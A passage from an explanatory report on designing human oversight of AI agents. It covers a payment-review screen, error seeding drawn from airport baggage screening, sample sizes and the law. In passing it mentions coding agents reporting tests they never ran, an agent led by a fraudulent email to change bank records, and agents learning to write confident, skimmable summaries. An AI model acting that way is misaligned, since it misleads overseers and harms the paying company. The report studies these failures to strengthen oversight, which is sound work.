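| Completed check | The invoice total equals the order total. This does not cover delivery or who owns the account. |
| Actions | Hold and phone the supplier; pay for 360 boxes; ask the agent for evidence; release; reject |

**The decision.** "Approve" could mean accepting the invoice, the new account or the transfer, so the first line states what will happen. The reason for this comes from the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, in which an order to make air defense launchers "ready" had the effect of an order to fire. Yan's experiment with an agent used plain descriptions of each action but did not compare them with other wordings.

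Ordinary software should copy company records to the review screen directly from the purchasing, warehouse and supplier files, without passing them through the language model, because coding agents have sometimes reported tests they never ran. The agent must also be unable to edit the files. If it had changed the supplier's bank details after reading a fraudulent email, the "account on file" would match the invoice and make it look genuine.

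**Assumptions.** The evidence for listing an agent's assumptions also comes from work on agents, but it is weak. Adding such a list to Magentic-UI's full trace did not reduce the share of wrong answers that people accepted. An agent also can't list an assumption it has not identified. For example, if it never looked up the delivery, it would not mention the missing boxes.

**Conflicts and gaps.** Software should find conflicts and gaps by comparing the records. In research that did not involve AI agents, Park and colleagues found that people noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps, which is a reason to show each gap as an entry on the screen. The Navy's decision aid had a similar panel, but officers consulted it less than the other panels.

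Programmers often trusted a coding agent's work because it had passed its tests, so the review screen states what each completed check leaves out. The studies of these programmers did not test whether such a statement helps. In computer-aided detection, only a strong warning with instructions reduced over-reliance, so the screen should also give an instruction, such as "Phone the supplier on the number in our files, not the one on the invoice."

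**Actions.** A clerk with doubts needs an option between paying and refusing. But in research that didn't involve agents, people rarely withheld judgment once they had seen AI advice, so a "hold" button might get little use. The screen could preselect "Hold and phone the supplier" whenever the account has changed. Most people working alone on manipulative web pages accepted a harmful preselected setting, which suggests that a safe one could influence clerks just as much. Preselecting the hold would also lead to some unnecessary phone calls.

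This screen takes longer to read than the agent's one-line report. If each payment takes a clerk 60 seconds instead of 15, reviewing 200 payments takes an extra two and a half hours. The company could show the full screen only for large payments, payments with a conflict or gap, and a random sample of the rest.

### Deciding item by item or all at once

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues studied how people approach a large batch of AI decisions. They held four workshops, each with three people who had graded work in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer and comparing their grade with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant said the layout had brought back old grading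 habits.

Participants then designed their own screens on paper. All four groups sorted or filtered the answers so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject decision for each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them.

A single "finish" button may suit grades that a teacher can still correct, but it would be dangerous for payments. Payments the clerk had not opened would go out unless the clerk objected, much as Patriot's automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. The company could let clerks approve small payments without conflicts as a batch, but require a separate decision on every other payment. Separating the task of finding problems from the task of fixing them suits payments better, since a clerk could flag a changed account in seconds and leave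 the phone call to a colleague.

The workshops had only 12 participants and collected ideas and opinions. They did not measure how many errors people would catch with any of the designs. Some of the ideas could make oversight worse. One group added a cartoon penguin that danced or smiled at good student answers, which could suggest a verdict before the overseer had read the answer. Faas and colleagues caution that giving the AI a human-like character may increase bias.

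### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have long used threat image projection to measure what baggage screeners miss. Software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, they inspect the bag again with the inserted image removed.

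*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analyzed 1.2 million threat images that software inserted into X-ray images of bags, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to insert a threat into 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of these items. Screeners who caught more of the inserted threats also did better in the covert tests. Their odds of catching an item were about 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation in their score on inserted threats.

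This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure real ability. But screeners caught a larger share of inserted images than of smuggled items, so a screener who catches 90% of inserted images may catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

Scoring one person fairly takes a lot of data. In the periods when the average score was below 90%, a reliability of 0.7 required roughly 100 inserted images per screener. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which required 214 images on average. Later, when most screeners caught nearly all the images, telling them apart took more images. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize images that stayed in use for years.

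Some inserted images are also easy to recognize as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of threats inserted among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those inserted into bags. Screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon. Similarly, a clerk might recognize a seeded invoice by an odd reference number without checking the payment.

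The airport system also had no usable count of false alarms, because screeners stopped many bags for other reasons, such as oversized liquids. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a screener with a high score is good at recognizing threats or simply stops a lot of bags.

Real threats are extremely rare, which makes them harder to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

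Inserting extra targets counteracts this effect, but it may mainly make people readier to report a target. In Chen and Howe's experiments, people searched for faint letters or blobs that stood in for tumors and appeared in 4% of the images. The experiments compared having two people search every image with having one person search each image after extra images with targets had raised the share containing one to 44%. The second procedure increased both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing gain in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. Only 14 people did the first searches in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest gain. They also compared inserting targets with adding a second reader, so they don't show that inserted targets are useless where there is no second reader.

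Seeding errors can therefore change the behavior it is meant to measure. If a company seeds errors in 3% of payments when only 0.3% of real ones are wrong, its clerks may become stricter. The company can still compare two screens fairly if both show the same share of errors, but catch rates may fall once the seeding stops.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no inserted threat. The payment software could avoid this by waiting until the end of the day to reveal which errors were seeded. It would still have to block any seeded payment that a clerk released.

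### Comparing two payment screens

The company could take past payments whose correct outcomes it knows and add errors to some of them. It should put the errors in the invoices and records before the agent processes them, because changing only the agent's report might make it conflict with the rest of the screen in a way that a real error would not. The company could then randomly assign clerks to the old or the new screen. Both groups should see the same saved output from the agent.

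The test should include several types of error, such as a changed account, a short delivery, a duplicate invoice and a price above the agreed rate. Some should be errors that the new screen doesn't display. The screen in the example has no line for the agreed rate, so a clerk would have to open the contract to find an overcharge. If the company tested only changed accounts, the new screen would almost certainly do better, but the company would not learn whether clerks had stopped looking for other errors.

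The share of errors should also be close to the real one, because a test in which half the payments are wrong would make clerks unusually alert. For each screen, the company should then record:

- the share of seeded errors that clerks caught, by type;
- the share of correct payments that they held or rejected;
- the time they took;
- their confidence in each decision, separately for right and wrong decisions.

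Clerks should also give a reason for each hold, because they may stop a payment without finding the seeded error. For example, a clerk might question the delivery when the error is in the account.

The second measure can change whether a screen seems worth using. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 payments are wrong. The new screen raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, but it also raises the share of correct payments that clerks hold from 2% to 5%. Clerks then catch four more errors and hold 29 more correct payments, or about seven for each extra error caught. If each needless hold takes ten minutes to clear up, each extra error caught takes over an hour of work. That is worthwhile for a £1,840 overpayment but not for a £5 one. Sensitivity (*d′*) would rise only from 1.80 to 1.90, so the new screen would mostly have made clerks more inclined to hold payments, and telling them to hold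 more might work almost as well.

### How many errors the test needs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of errors that clerks catch with the old and new screens. The number of independent error trials needed for each screen is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

An error trial is one clerk's review of one payment with a seeded error. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 40% to 60%,

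$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.24)}{0.20^2} \approx 95.$$

Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 trials per screen, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

Ninety-five trials by one clerk would not be enough, even though they would give a precise estimate of that clerk's catch rate. A careful clerk tends to catch many errors and a careless one few, so each further trial with the same person adds less information about clerks in general. If each clerk sees *m* errors and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical), the number of trials has to be multiplied by

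$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The following table assumes that *ρ* is 0.2 and that 2% of payments contain an error:

| Seeded errors per clerk | Error trials needed per screen | Clerks needed per screen | Payments per clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| 5 | 171 | 35 | 250 |
| 10 | 266 | 27 | 500 |

Ten clerks who each saw ten errors would complete 100 trials, but these would provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones. Most companies do not have 70 accounts clerks. A smaller company could have each clerk use both screens, in random order and with different payments, and compare each clerk's two results. This removes the effect of some clerks being more careful than others, but what clerks learn from the first screen may affect how they use the second.

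A test that repeats one seeded error would mainly measure how hard that error is to find, since programmers caught some silent defects far more often than others. The company should use many different errors and include the same set on both screens.

### Leaving fewer errors for people to catch

Even if the new screen raised the catch rate to 60%, clerks would still miss four errors in ten. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseers may also get worse over time, because people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves and so become less able to judge it. If developers use these approvals to train the agent, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but the paper is an argument based on earlier research and does not report an experiment that follows overseers of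 agents over time.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs. They also suggest seeding errors in everyday work and giving anyone who misses one a break, a different job or retraining. The airport results suggest caution about judging individuals this way. At one seeded error per working day, collecting 100 trials from a clerk would take about five months. A break after a miss does little harm, but a few misses are poor grounds for discipline. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work to improve their score.

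They also recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval and using software to verify anything that doesn't require judgment, which would make the company less dependent on the clerk's attention. For example, the payment software could reject any account that differs from the one on file and any invoice number it has already paid.

Suppose such rules stop 12 of the 20 errors in every 1,000 payments. Without the rules, clerks who catch 60% of errors miss eight. With the rules, only eight errors reach the clerks, who miss about three at the same rate. They might catch a smaller share of these errors, which are rarer and probably harder to see, but even if they caught none, they would miss eight, the same number as without the rules. Adding human review to Anthropic's automatic check would barely have raised the share of dangerous commands caught, so improving the check would probably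 have helped more than improving the prompt.

Warnings are a less certain remedy than limits. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's response to crashes in which drivers misused its driver-assistance system. In December 2023, the company recalled two million cars for a software update that included more prominent alerts. Four months later, regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

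Mitchell and colleagues reject the stronger claim that better AI will make human oversight unnecessary, partly because an agent serves people whose needs may conflict. In the payment example, software can detect a changed account, but a person still has to decide whether to believe the supplier's explanation.

### What the law asks of an oversight interface

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on outputs. The systems must have suitable interface tools, and overseers must be able to interpret an output, override it and stop the system. Two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for uses such as policing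 and border control. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticize the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias. The duty applies to the provider, while the organization using the system controls other causes of the bias, such as how it organizes the overseers' work. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. Skitka's results support their doubts about awareness, since most commission errors remained even after the best training.

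These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system that grades exams could fall under these rules, but one that pays a company's suppliers probably would not.

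The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires weapon interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators". One way to achieve this, according to the directive, is to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Scharre (2023) notes that the directive's 2012 version did not require technologies to be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant personnel.

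If Patriot had met the directive's interface requirements in 2003, its screens should have made clear that the system would fire by itself once a launcher was ready. The directive also requires realistic testing. But neither its paragraph on interfaces nor Article 14 sets a share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch, so a developer could satisfy the wording without knowing whether its overseers catch 40% or 60% of errors.
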